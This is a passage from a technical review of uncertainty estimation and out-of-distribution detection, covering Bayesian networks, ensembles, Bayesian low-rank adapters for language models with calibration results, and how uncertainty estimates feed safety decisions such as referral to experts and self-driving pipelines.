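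Larger models wrongly accepted fewer out-of-distribution images. On ImageNet-OOD, the highest-probability score accepted 83.2% of the images with a ResNet-18 and 56.2% with ViT-G/14, the largest model tested, which was pretrained on 142 million images. The choice of score also mattered. With ViT-G/14 on Textures, the highest-probability score accepted 48.0% of the images, while entropy accepted 33.2%.

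Pretraining may help partly because the model has already seen the supposedly unfamiliar classes. In a comparison of 54 models, Li and colleagues found that detection on ImageNet-OOD was much better for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come.

Uncertainty can also wrongly flag ambiguous in-distribution photographs as out-of-distribution. Many ImageNet pictures show objects from several classes, and models are rightly less certain about them. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty to distinguish these pictures from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty should help, because a familiar but ambiguous picture should have high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty. The experiment used single networks, so it is evidence against using total uncertainty as a detector, but it does not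 test disagreement between models.

A model can be right to accept an unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It accepted about 95% of the sentence pairs from a dataset drawn from image captions. Those pairs pose the same task with the same three labels, so the model may well have answered them correctly. Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a system should handle a shift or report it. Developers often design networks to ignore harmless changes, such as an object's position in the picture, and such a network's predictions cannot reveal those changes.

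### Distances between features and training on outliers

Some detectors measure how far an input's features lie from the training features instead of using the predicted probabilities. Li and colleagues studied the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the distance to the nearest class centre relative to how much the training features vary in each direction. They trained a ResNet-18 that separated airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When they used the distance to detect dogs as out-of-distribution, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the training task did not require features that separate dogs from cats. SNGP and DUE constrain the network to prevent such feature collapse, but the constraint does not ensure that the features that matter for a new class will stand out.

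To estimate the best possible result for any feature-based method, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Even for ViT-G/14, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five percentage points below perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is too strong because a nonlinear classifier might separate some features that a linear one cannot.

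Real detectors performed much worse than that linear classifier. Much of the gap came from not knowing which features to use. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to select the most useful feature directions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

Outlier exposure is meant to supply the missing information during training. The developer adds outlier images and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them. In a test with CIFAR-10, this improved detection on most datasets of new classes, though not on handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered or newly sourced images of the CIFAR-10 classes. Training a network to be uncertain about a wide range of images seems to make it worse at labelling unusual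 images of familiar classes. Methods that use outlier images or context points to shape a Bayesian network's uncertainty could have the same drawback, so their evaluations should include accuracy under covariate shift.

A separate "none of these" class has a related weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

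### Does epistemic uncertainty disappear as data accumulate?

Li and colleagues also argue that more in-distribution data make Bayesian methods and ensembles worse at detecting OOD inputs. With unlimited data, they say, the posterior collapses, leaving almost no uncertainty about the model's parameters. If epistemic uncertainty measured whether inputs were OOD, we would then have to conclude that no OOD inputs exist.

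An experiment with a last-layer Laplace approximation illustrates the claim. The features came from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, and the last layer classified airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the posterior contracted and out-of-distribution detection worsened, approaching the performance of the MAP solution.

In D'Angelo and Henning's example with only two possible functions, the data remove all epistemic uncertainty, even at inputs far from any observation. But a weight that always multiplies zero during training keeps its prior distribution, no matter how many training examples there are. Whether the uncertainty disappears therefore depends on which parameters the model treats as uncertain and how the training data vary.

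The earlier linear model with prior and noise variances of 1 shows both outcomes. If the features are uncorrelated, the posterior variance of the score at input *x* after *n* examples is

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \sum_j \frac{x_j^2}{1 + n v_j}$$

where *vⱼ* is the average squared value of feature *j* in the training data. The table gives this variance for a new input that has a value of 3 on one feature and 0 on all the others.

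| Average squared value in training | 100 examples | 10,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.089 | 0.0009 | 0.000009 |
| 0.01 | 4.5 | 0.089 | 0.0009 |
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Even slight variation in a feature across the training data eventually removes the uncertainty. Features from a network trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes probably all vary slightly among photographs of airplanes, dogs and trucks, so we would expect the collapse that Li and colleagues observed. Their model also held every earlier layer fixed, so it had no uncertainty about how the network computes its features. A posterior over the first layer could remain uncertain about combinations of pixels unused in training.

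However, persistent uncertainty about the weights is not enough to detect out-of-distribution inputs. In *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Rügamer (2026) examines networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and more units than the true function requires. The surplus units can split the contribution of one necessary unit in infinitely many ways, and neither the data nor a normal prior favours any one split.

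Suppose the true function is 4 relu(*x*). One unit can compute it as 2 relu(2*x*). Two units can compute it as relu(*x*) + √3 relu(√3 *x*), which equals relu(*x*) + 3 relu(*x*). The squared weights sum to 8 in both cases, so the prior gives both settings the same density. No amount of data can distinguish the two settings because they make the same prediction at every input, so the difference in their weights can't help detect out-of-distribution inputs.

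Rügamer shows that if the posterior concentrates on the weight settings that all represent the same function, the variance of the prediction at any fixed input goes to zero, even though the weights remain uncertain. In a simulation with up to 16,384 examples, predictions converged on the true function while the total variance of the weights stayed level.

This is consistent with the result about weights that multiply zero. Rügamer assumes that the inputs fill a region with some extent in every direction, and does not consider distribution shift. A pixel that is always black violates this assumption, so functions can agree on every image where that pixel is black and still differ on images where it is not. Only this kind of remaining uncertainty about the function can help detect an unfamiliar input.

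### Smaller uncertainty can still rank inputs correctly

A collapse in epistemic uncertainty also need not prevent detection, because researchers score detectors by AUROC, which depends on how a detector ranks inputs and not on the size of its scores. Epistemic uncertainty could shrink towards zero everywhere and still be much larger on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

For example, a two-class model might have two features whose average squared values in training are 1 and 0.01. A familiar input has feature values (1, 0) and an unfamiliar one has (0, 3). If their mean scores are 3 and 4 respectively, the model favours a class more strongly on the unfamiliar input. We can roughly estimate the variances with the linear formula and convert the scores to probabilities with the approximation Kristiadi and colleagues used.

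| Examples | Variance, familiar | Variance, unfamiliar | Confidence, familiar | Confidence, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0099 | 4.5 | 0.952 | 0.917 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.089 | 0.953 | 0.981 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0009 | 0.953 | 0.982 |

A detector that uses the confidence of the averaged prediction ranks the two inputs correctly with 100 examples, when the prediction is less confident on the unfamiliar input, but puts them in the wrong order with 10,000. The variance ranks them correctly at every size, and the ratio between the two variances grows from about 450 to 900. With a million examples, mutual information, the epistemic part of the entropy, would still be about 350 times higher on the unfamiliar input.

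Li and colleagues used the highest class probability as the score in their Laplace experiment. As the posterior contracts, that score must approach the MAP solution's, as they found. We can't tell from this experiment whether a score that isolates disagreement would also have worsened.

There are limits to this defence. A threshold chosen with 100 examples would be useless with a million, and errors in an approximate posterior could easily swamp a variance of 0.0009. When *n* is large and every feature varies, the linear formula also reduces to

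$$\mathrm{Var}(x) \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_j \frac{x_j^2}{v_j}$$

which ranks inputs by a form of Mahalanobis distance. The posterior over the last layer then fails in the same way as other feature distances when the earlier layers give dogs and cats the same features.

### Evidence that Bayesian scores detect better

Bayesian networks show their clearest advantage when training sets are small. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained ordinary and Bayesian versions of a small network on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 MNIST digits. They tested out-of-distribution detection on pictures of clothing, characters from 50 alphabets, Japanese characters and letters in various fonts. For the Bayesian version, they averaged over 500 settings of the weights.

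The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four unfamiliar datasets. Raina and Schmah devised the distance score, which compares an input's raw class scores with those of the nearest training examples, both overall and within each class.

| Score | 500 images | 1,000 images | 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, ordinary network | 0.468 | 0.733 | 0.794 |
| Entropy, Bayesian average | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.956 |
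| Mutual information, Bayesian | 0.867 | 0.904 | 0.953 |
| Distance score, ordinary network | 0.849 | 0.870 | 0.940 |
| Distance score, Bayesian | 0.904 | 0.938 | 0.964 |

With 500 images, the ordinary network's entropy was worse than guessing, mainly because the network was more certain about characters from other alphabets than about digits. The Bayesian network also classified more accurately (92.6% compared with 84.2%), which may explain part of its lead. With 5,000 images, the accuracies were close, at 97.9% and 97.0%, but the gap between the entropy scores remained large, so better classification is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

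Most of that gap disappeared when the ordinary network used the distance score. A developer with 5,000 images could therefore get much of the benefit from a single network by changing the score. The comparison didn't include a deep ensemble, so it doesn't show whether the advantage requires a posterior over weights.

Mutual information became better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs as the training set grew, contrary to the trend that Li and colleagues describe. But the training set was very small to begin with and grew only tenfold, so this is weak evidence about what happens with millions of images. When the training set is small, adding data may help a network learn what digits look like faster than it removes useful disagreement between models.

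The results on CIFAR-10 were less favourable to epistemic uncertainty. Raina and Schmah started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Averaged over four unfamiliar datasets, the ordinary network's entropy had an AUROC of 0.905 and the Bayesian entropy 0.912. The best Bayesian score, the largest raw class score after averaging over the posterior, reached 0.926. Mutual information, which measures disagreement among the sampled networks, reached only 0.687. The prior was centred on the pretrained weights, which may have kept the sampled networks too similar to disagree much, but Raina and Schmah did not test this. A Bayesian network can therefore be a slightly better detector than an ordinary one even when disagreement among its samples is a poor signal.

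Mutual information did better in a separate test. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured detection on three unfamiliar datasets. Mutual information's AUROC was 0.829 to 0.837 for Monte Carlo dropout, 0.856 to 0.872 for deep ensembles and 0.845 to 0.865 for a Laplace approximation. A cruder measure, which counts disagreement only when models prefer different classes, scored 0.701 to 0.826. They did not test a single network's confidence, so their results show which measure of disagreement works best but not whether measuring disagreement is necessary. In the comparison by Izmailov and colleagues, HMC detected unfamiliar images slightly better than a deep ensemble did.

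Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared uncertainty methods at a larger scale in *probly*, a software package and benchmark. They used ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and averaged each result over three runs. A single network was highly competitive at selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer and the evaluator measures accuracy on the remaining images. However, deep ensembles clearly outperformed the single network at OOD detection on Textures and iNaturalist, as did CreRL, a method that represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single average.

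The contrast makes sense because the tasks call for different scores. In selective prediction, a model should reject whatever it is likely to get wrong, including familiar but ambiguous pictures, so the benchmark used total uncertainty. For OOD detection, the benchmark used epistemic uncertainty, which should be low on such pictures. A single network provides only the uncertainty within its one prediction.

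ImageNet has more than a million training images, so a large training set does not by itself make ensembles useless as detectors. This is weaker evidence for exact Bayesian inference, because ensemble members can keep disagreeing when training has led them to different solutions, even where the exact posterior would have become certain. The comparison used only one size of training set, so it does not show whether the advantage shrinks as the training set grows.

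Textures and iNaturalist are relatively easy cases because their images differ greatly from most of ImageNet. A method that does better on them may not do better on a new class that closely resembles a familiar one, as lymphoma may resemble other tissue. Not every method designed to measure epistemic uncertainty helped. Evidential networks, which are single networks trained to output a distribution over possible predictions, were among the worst at detection.

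### Why a density model does not settle the matter

If classifiers learn the wrong quantity, an obvious alternative is to model P(*x*) directly and flag inputs with low density. Li and colleagues object that this is still not the quantity a detector needs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is OOD depend on a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{familiar} \mid x)} \propto \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})}$$

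A density model estimates how likely an input is under the familiar data, but not under the unfamiliar data. In one example, both follow normal distributions with variance 1, but the familiar data have mean 0 and the unfamiliar data have mean 2. A perfect density model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.855. A rule that flags only high values reaches 0.921, because the unfamiliar data lie mostly on that side, but no one could choose that rule from the familiar data alone.

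Density also depends on how finely a model distinguishes between inputs, so someone has to decide which differences count. Li and colleagues imagine training data that is half dogs and half cats, with the dogs split evenly among 1,000 breeds and the cats among 10. A model that captures the frequency of each breed would treat any given dog as 100 times less likely than any given cat, although both animals are familiar.

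In experiments, density models that fit the data better were not reliably better detectors. When Li and colleagues deliberately worsened the fit of a simple density model of ImageNet features, its detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. It could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately despite never having trained on them.

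### A test of the dispute

To test whether more data makes epistemic uncertainty a worse detector, researchers would have to vary only the amount of training data. They could train one architecture on subsets ranging from a few hundred images to more than a million, with the same classes in each. At every size, they would compare a MAP network, a last-layer posterior, a posterior over all layers and a deep ensemble. A smaller version of the experiment could include HMC.

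Researchers should report confidence, total entropy and mutual information separately for each method. If the collapse argument is right, the AUROC of mutual information should fall as the amount of data grows. If only the size of the uncertainty shrinks, mutual information should keep its AUROC, but the confidence of the averaged prediction should lose its advantage over MAP.

The unfamiliar images should include classes close to the training classes, very different classes, and familiar classes that vary in a way the training images did not. A posterior over all layers would probably keep its advantage longest on this last group. The test set also needs ambiguous familiar images with the same total uncertainty as the unfamiliar ones. This would extend Abe and colleagues' check of disagreement to new classes.

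## Do the methods carry over to large language models?

A posterior over every layer is feasible for a small image network, but not for a language model with 7 billion weights. A Laplace approximation over all the weights would need a Hessian with 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would fill about 98 million terabytes at two bytes each. Mean-field variational inference would only double the number of values to learn, but it would have to run throughout pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from a large amount of text. A deep ensemble would repeat pretraining for every member.

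In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) argue that Bayesian methods have more to offer in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Fine-tuning sets are often small, so they leave more uncertainty about the right model. Fine-tuned models also tend to be overconfident, whereas large pretrained models seem reasonably well calibrated. And because fine-tuning needs much less computation, the extra computation for Bayesian methods is more manageable.

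### Low-rank adaptation

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. They leave each pretrained weight matrix *W* as it is and learn a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, *B* is 4,096 × 8 and *A* is 8 × 4,096, so together they contain 65,536 weights, 1/256 as many as *W*. *B* starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins.

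A Bayesian version keeps *W* fixed and averages over a posterior on *A* and *B* alone. Yang and colleagues used about 6 million adapter weights for Llama2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. The full Hessian for just the adapter weights would have 36 trillion entries, so the adapter posterior still has to be approximate.

### Four posteriors over an adapter

In Laplace-LoRA, Yang and colleagues train an adapter in the ordinary way, then use KFAC to estimate the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. For each thin matrix, KFAC needs an 8-by-8 factor and a 4,096-by-4,096 factor. The larger factor is as big as the weight matrix that LoRA avoids training, so they store a low-rank version of it. At prediction time, they treat the model's scores as a linear function of the adapter weights.

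Computing the curvature added only 1–5% to memory use during fine-tuning. During prediction, however, Laplace-LoRA needed far more memory than any other method in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark of adapter methods (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), and the gap widened as the language model grew.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, object that a Laplace approximation can describe only the area around the adapter that training found. BLoB uses variational inference to learn a mean and a variance for every entry of *A* during fine-tuning. It keeps a single value for each entry of *B*, because random values in both matrices would make the model fluctuate too much early in training. This also halves the extra memory. But noise in *A* reaches the layer's output only through the eight columns of *B*, so the uncertainty added at that layer covers at most 8 of the 4,096 output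 directions.

BLoB averages its predictions over ten samples of the weights. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions with four options, this gave 81.5% accuracy and a calibration error (ECE) of 3.8 points. Using only the mean weights gave 82.7% and 8.4 points, so sampling improved calibration but slightly reduced accuracy.

In *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) take a finished adapter and, without further training, add random noise to *A*, scaled so that it has the same size in each direction that *B* can produce. One number, σ, sets the noise level for all layers. A binary search finds the largest σ that keeps the loss on an "anchor" dataset within a set tolerance of its original value, typically 0.3%. Shi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this search is equivalent to a generalised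 form of variational inference.

The user chooses the tolerance, much like a prior variance. If the anchor loss is 0.5, a tolerance of 0.3% permits a change of 0.0015. If the adapter has nearly memorised the anchor data and its loss is 0.01, the permitted change is only 0.00003. Such an adapter probably needs its confidence reduced most, and Shi and colleagues note that an overfitted adapter can usually take a larger tolerance. The anchor data are also familiar to the model, so the search limits how much noise raises the loss on familiar data but doesn't check how uncertain the model becomes on unfamiliar data.

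*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) generates both *A* and *B* from much smaller random matrices, which are 9 by 9 in the main experiments. A normalising flow, which is a learned invertible function, lets the distribution of these small matrices have a shape other than a bell curve. The method adds about 0.42 million weights to an ordinary adapter's 4.48 million and takes about 1.2 times as long to train. Predictions take about 1.5 times as long with two samples and 2.8 times as long with four.

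Lin and colleagues report that Bayesian-LoRA reduces calibration error by up to 84%. That figure comes from the small version of WinoGrande, a set of two-option fill-in-the-blank questions, with training and test questions drawn from the same dataset. The error was 30.8 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 12.8 with temperature scaling, 7.8 with Laplace-LoRA and 4.9 with Bayesian-LoRA. Bayesian-LoRA's negative log-likelihood on these questions was 0.79, worse than the 0.69 from giving both options 50%, so it must still have made some very confident mistakes.

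Part of the improvement may also come from label smoothing, a training technique that discourages probabilities near 100%. Lin and colleagues used it for Bayesian-LoRA, but most of their baseline figures are identical to those published by Yang and colleagues, who did not mention label smoothing. In a control run on OpenBookQA with almost no randomness in the adapter, the calibration error was 9.8 points, compared with 5.7 for the full method. If the control used the same smoothing, the randomness accounts for most of the improvement.

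### Fine-tuning on one question set and testing on another

Researchers usually test distribution shift by fine-tuning Llama2-7B on OpenBookQA and then asking it questions from other datasets. ARC, which has an easy and a challenging part, consists of school science questions, as OpenBookQA does, and counts as a small shift. MMLU, which contains exam questions on many subjects, counts as a large shift.

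The next table gives Yang and colleagues' results. Each cell shows accuracy, then ECE, both in percent. The last column averages the results for computer science, engineering, law and health.

| Method | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.7 / 16.1 | 67.9 / 22.2 | 77.7 / 15.8 | 42.2 / 35.5 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 79.3 / 13.3 | 69.0 / 18.5 | 77.0 / 13.4 | 42.6 / 31.5 |
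| Laplace-LoRA | 78.9 / 6.4 | 69.2 / 8.8 | 78.5 / 6.2 | 42.7 / 21.0 |

Laplace-LoRA was much better calibrated than the ensemble on every set, but its calibration error still more than tripled between OpenBookQA and MMLU. Its average negative log-likelihood on the four MMLU subjects was 1.54, worse than the 1.39 it would have scored by giving each of the four options 25%. It scored worse even though it chose the right option far more often than chance, because it was too confident in its mistakes.

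Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with college chemistry and physics from MMLU.

| Method | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | Chemistry | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.5 / 12.6 | 66.2 / 22.2 | 75.1 / 16.5 | 40.6 / 21.7 | 28.8 / 29.6 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 81.4 / 13.3 | 67.3 / 7.6 | 75.2 / 6.4 | 43.8 / 12.0 | 30.6 / 17.5 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 82.1 / 8.7 | 69.1 / 5.8 | 74.9 / 8.5 | 44.1 / 10.8 | 31.6 / 13.9 |
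| BLoB, ten samples | 81.5 / 3.8 | 67.7 / 9.6 | 76.4 / 5.5 | 44.8 / 9.8 | 31.6 / 18.3 |

BLoB was clearly the best calibrated method on familiar questions, but under shift it was about level with the ensemble and Laplace-LoRA. The ensemble's calibration error on ARC-Challenge was 7.6 points here and 18.5 in the earlier experiment, although both ensembles combined three adapters for the same language model. The ensemble was also better calibrated on ARC than on the questions it was trained for, the reverse of the usual pattern. Another table by Wang and colleagues gives its error on OpenBookQA as 15.3 instead of 13.3. These figures are too inconsistent to show whether an adapter posterior beats an ensemble under shift.

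Lin and colleagues included temperature scaling, and used the same four MMLU subjects as Yang and colleagues.

| Method | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 77.7 / 7.2 | 68.0 / 9.4 | 76.7 / 6.3 | 43.3 / 18.2 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 78.1 / 3.5 | 69.2 / 5.5 | 78.5 / 3.1 | 42.7 / 17.2 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 81.5 / 3.8 | 67.7 / 9.6 | 76.3 / 5.5 | 42.9 / 19.2 |
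| Bayesian-LoRA | 81.6 / 5.7 | 69.5 / 8.1 | 78.9 / 5.2 | 43.1 / 15.2 |

Bayesian-LoRA had the lowest average calibration error on MMLU, though it did worse than temperature scaling on engineering (20.4 points against 16.1). It beat temperature scaling by 3 points on average, but the temperature-scaled error had a standard deviation of about 5 points between training runs. Its negative log-likelihood averaged 1.28 over the four subjects, compared with 1.41 for temperature scaling and 1.39 for Laplace-LoRA. It was the only one of the four methods to do better on this measure than giving every answer equal probability.

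The Laplace-LoRA figures seem to combine two different adapters from the earlier paper, one tested on OpenBookQA and another on the shifted questions, so small differences in this table mean little.

Samplawski and colleagues tested Training-Free Bayesianization under a different kind of shift. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights to answer questions about radiology images, then added increasing amounts of noise to the test images. Accuracy fell sharply for every method. At the highest noise level, ordinary fine-tuned models remained confident in their wrong answers, while models using Training-Free Bayesianization, BLoB or Laplace-LoRA were much less confident. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

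Lin and colleagues compared Training-Free Bayesianization with their own method, Bayesian-LoRA, on familiar questions using a newer Llama model. Both were about 83% accurate on ARC-Challenge, but the calibration error was 6.5 points for Training-Free Bayesianization and 3.2 for Bayesian-LoRA.

Temperature scaling compares better with Bayesian methods on language models than it did on damaged photographs, where ensembles clearly beat it. Samplawski and colleagues also found it competitive with BLoB and Training-Free Bayesianization on OpenBookQA, across models from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They recommend it to anyone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier and can collect validation data. It needs one forward pass per prediction, while most of the Bayesian methods they tested needed ten.

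Adapter posteriors looked most useful when training data were scarce. Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model on nested subsets of WinoGrande. The Bayesian methods had better uncertainty scores on the small subsets, but the scores of all methods converged as the subsets grew. We would expect this because a posterior contracts as data accumulate. A developer with plenty of fine-tuning data therefore has little reason to use an adapter posterior, at least on familiar questions.

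### What pretraining left uncertain

The adapter posterior treats the pretrained weights as certain. Suppose a model gives a medical answer log-odds of 2 over the alternative, and that this value has a variance of 4 across the pretrained models compatible with the pretraining text. Fine-tuning adds a variance of 0.25. With the approximation that Kristiadi and colleagues used for two classes, the average probability of the answer is 77% when both variances are included. An adapter posterior includes only the variance from fine-tuning and gives 87%, one point below the 88% from fixed weights.

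An ensemble of adapters on one pretrained model also fails to capture uncertainty about the pretrained weights, because its members share them. In the MMLU comparisons, every method had an average accuracy of about 43%, which suggests that the answers came mostly from pretraining and that fine-tuning on elementary science changed little. If so, uncertainty about the adapter leaves out most of what could be wrong.

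Yang and colleagues would reply that pretraining sets are so large that little uncertainty remains. That is plausible for common facts and ordinary prose, but less so for a rare disease that a few pages of the training text mention. Good average calibration cannot resolve this doubt, because questions about such rare topics have little effect on the average.

### When is a question out-of-distribution?

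A fine-tuned language model has two training distributions, the pretraining text and the fine-tuning set. If a model is fine-tuned on the elementary science questions in OpenBookQA, a law question from MMLU is far from the fine-tuning set, but the pretraining text may include legal textbooks or even the question itself. If the model learned the answer there, it should be confident, and a method that made it uncertain just because the question differed from the fine-tuning set would make it worse. Li and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in image models that had seen the supposedly unfamiliar classes during pretraining.

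The pretraining text is often too vast to search thoroughly, and many developers don't disclose it, so outside researchers often cannot tell whether a test measures generalisation or memory. Even a test set newer than the fine-tuning data may appear in the pretraining text. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen3 model on AIME mathematics competition problems up to 2023 and tested it on those from 2024, but Qwen3 came out in 2025, so its pretraining text could have included the test problems.

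For these reasons, Samplawski and colleagues consider the move from OpenBookQA to ARC or MMLU a poor test of robustness. They check headroom, their term for how much fine-tuning improves on the pretrained model. On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so there was almost no uncertainty for a posterior over the adapter weights to represent.

Some researchers prefer tasks that the pretrained model has not mastered and where they can control the distribution shift. In one task, the model works out the output of a randomly generated logic circuit, and fine-tuning raised accuracy from 38.7% to 84.2%. The same circuit can appear as a diagram or as a formula, so researchers can train on one form and test on the other. In another task, the model looks at a plot and picks the equation that produced it. A program can generate unlimited new examples, which are unlikely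 to overlap with the pretraining text. Defining OOD for pretrained models remains a problem, but in these tests researchers know how the training and test data differ.

### Written answers and larger models

Multiple-choice questions have a short list of possible answers, so a probability for each is easy to interpret. In free text, a model may give a word low probability because several synonyms would do equally well, even when the model has no uncertainty about the facts. Wang and colleagues list text generation among the areas where BLoB was still unproven.

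Lin and colleagues both fine-tuned and tested the models on worked solutions to mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. The calibration errors below are for the probabilities in the models' written reasoning. The larger model is a mixture of experts, which uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token (a word or part of a word).

| Method | 14B model, accuracy | 14B model, ECE | 30B model, accuracy | 30B model, ECE |
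|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.8 | 12.2 | 61.8 | 9.0 |
| Temperature scaling | 49.9 | 10.7 | 61.7 | 8.9 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 49.8 | 7.1 | 61.8 | 7.1 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 47.2 | 8.4 | 60.4 | 7.2 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 51.1 | 5.8 | 61.9 | 6.3 |

Here temperature scaling performed much worse than the Bayesian methods, which is the best evidence so far that an adapter posterior offers more than temperature scaling in free-form generation. However, the test involved no deliberate shift, and better-calibrated steps do not guarantee a good estimate of whether the final answer is right. The advantage of Bayesian-LoRA over ordinary fine-tuning was also smaller on the larger model. On Wikipedia prose, the calibration error fell only from 1.5 to 1.4 points.

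On the AIME test, which had only 30 problems, ordinary and Bayesian adapters both solved 80%, but the calibration error was 11.3 points with ordinary adapters and 5.3 with Bayesian ones. Lin and colleagues leave instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback to future work. Developers use both methods to turn a pretrained model into an assistant, so results from task-specific adapters may not carry over to deployed assistants.

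### Evidence that would count at deployed scale

A convincing test would use an instruction-tuned model as large as those companies now deploy, and have it write answers that can be graded right or wrong. Researchers should be able to search the pretraining text for the test questions or, failing that, generate new questions after training has finished. The task should leave room for improvement, and the researchers should introduce the shift themselves, as with the circuits.

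The comparison should use AUROC, which measures how well each method's confidences rank right answers above wrong ones. On questions with two answer options, temperature scaling raises or lowers all confidences without changing their order, so it cannot improve AUROC. A higher AUROC on shifted questions would therefore show that the posterior adds information about individual answers.

As with DistilBERT, researchers would also need to compare ensembles whose members share pretraining with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. On some questions, every adapter on a shared model might confidently give the same wrong answer while separately pretrained models disagree. A better posterior over the adapter could not supply the missing uncertainty on those questions.

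## Does acting on uncertainty make a deployed system safer?

An uncertainty estimate affects safety only if a person or another part of the system acts on it. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) include distribution shift among five research problems about accidents with machine learning. They worry about systems that perform badly in a new setting but wrongly indicate that they are performing well.

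"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses as its main example a cleaning robot that has learned to use harsh chemicals on factory floors and then uses them in an office, or tries to wash a pet with soap. In another example, an automated controller overloads the grid because it is confident that a region lacks electricity when it does not. A wrong medical diagnosis is more dangerous when the model is confident, because nobody flags it for review. Safety checks that rely on learned models, such as one that decides whether a route is clear, can also fail without warning when the model is confident but wrong.

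Amodei and colleagues want a system to perform well on new data most of the time, and to recognise when it is performing badly so that it can ask for help or act conservatively. They do not single out Bayesian methods, and they consider keeping a system suitably uncertain on new data an unsolved problem. The survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) goes further. It matches particular causes of shift to particular safety problems and argues that researchers can adapt methods from one field to the other.

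### From a probability to an action

Suppose an uncorrected error carries a loss of 10 and referring a case to a human expert carries a loss of 1. If the chance of error is *p*, letting the model decide carries an average loss of 10*p*. The hospital should therefore refer the case when *p* exceeds 10%. The table shows what happens when the model's estimate of *p* is wrong, assuming the expert is always right.

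| Reported chance of error | True chance of error | Action | Average cost | Cost of the better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Keep | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 30% | Keep | 3 | 1 |
| 15% | 5% | Refer | 1 | 0.5 |

Overconfidence causes greater loss here than underconfidence, and it is also more common under shift because confidence usually falls less than accuracy. If the expert is wrong in 4% of cases, the average loss from a referral is 1.4 and the threshold rises to 14%.

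A fixed threshold like this needs calibrated probabilities. Many clinics instead have a fixed amount of expert time, so they can refer only, say, the most uncertain 20% of cases. For this, the model must rank its likely errors as more uncertain than its likely successes, but its probabilities don't have to be calibrated.

Referral also requires a person who can answer in time. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent may act too often or too fast for people to check, and that it may be unclear what to ask them when the outputs are complex. A system could instead fall back on a cautious policy or collect more information, for example by moving closer to a speaker it cannot hear clearly. It could also try a risky action in a controlled environment first.

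### Passing uncertainty through a self-driving car

A self-driving car typically has a perception stage that identifies objects, a prediction stage that forecasts their movements and a decision stage that controls the car. In *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017), McAllister, Gal and colleagues argue that each stage should pass a probability distribution to the next instead of a single best guess. They cite the first fatal crash of an assisted-driving system, in which the perception component mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky and the error carried through to motion planning.

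Their illustration is an oncoming car that is about to turn across the road at an intersection. We can add numbers to it. Suppose the perception stage gives a 30% chance that the other car's indicator is on. Cars with the indicator on turn 90% of the time, and cars with it off turn 5% of the time. If perception passes on only its best guess, "off", the prediction stage gives a 5% chance of a turn. If it passes on the whole distribution, the chance is

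$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.305$$

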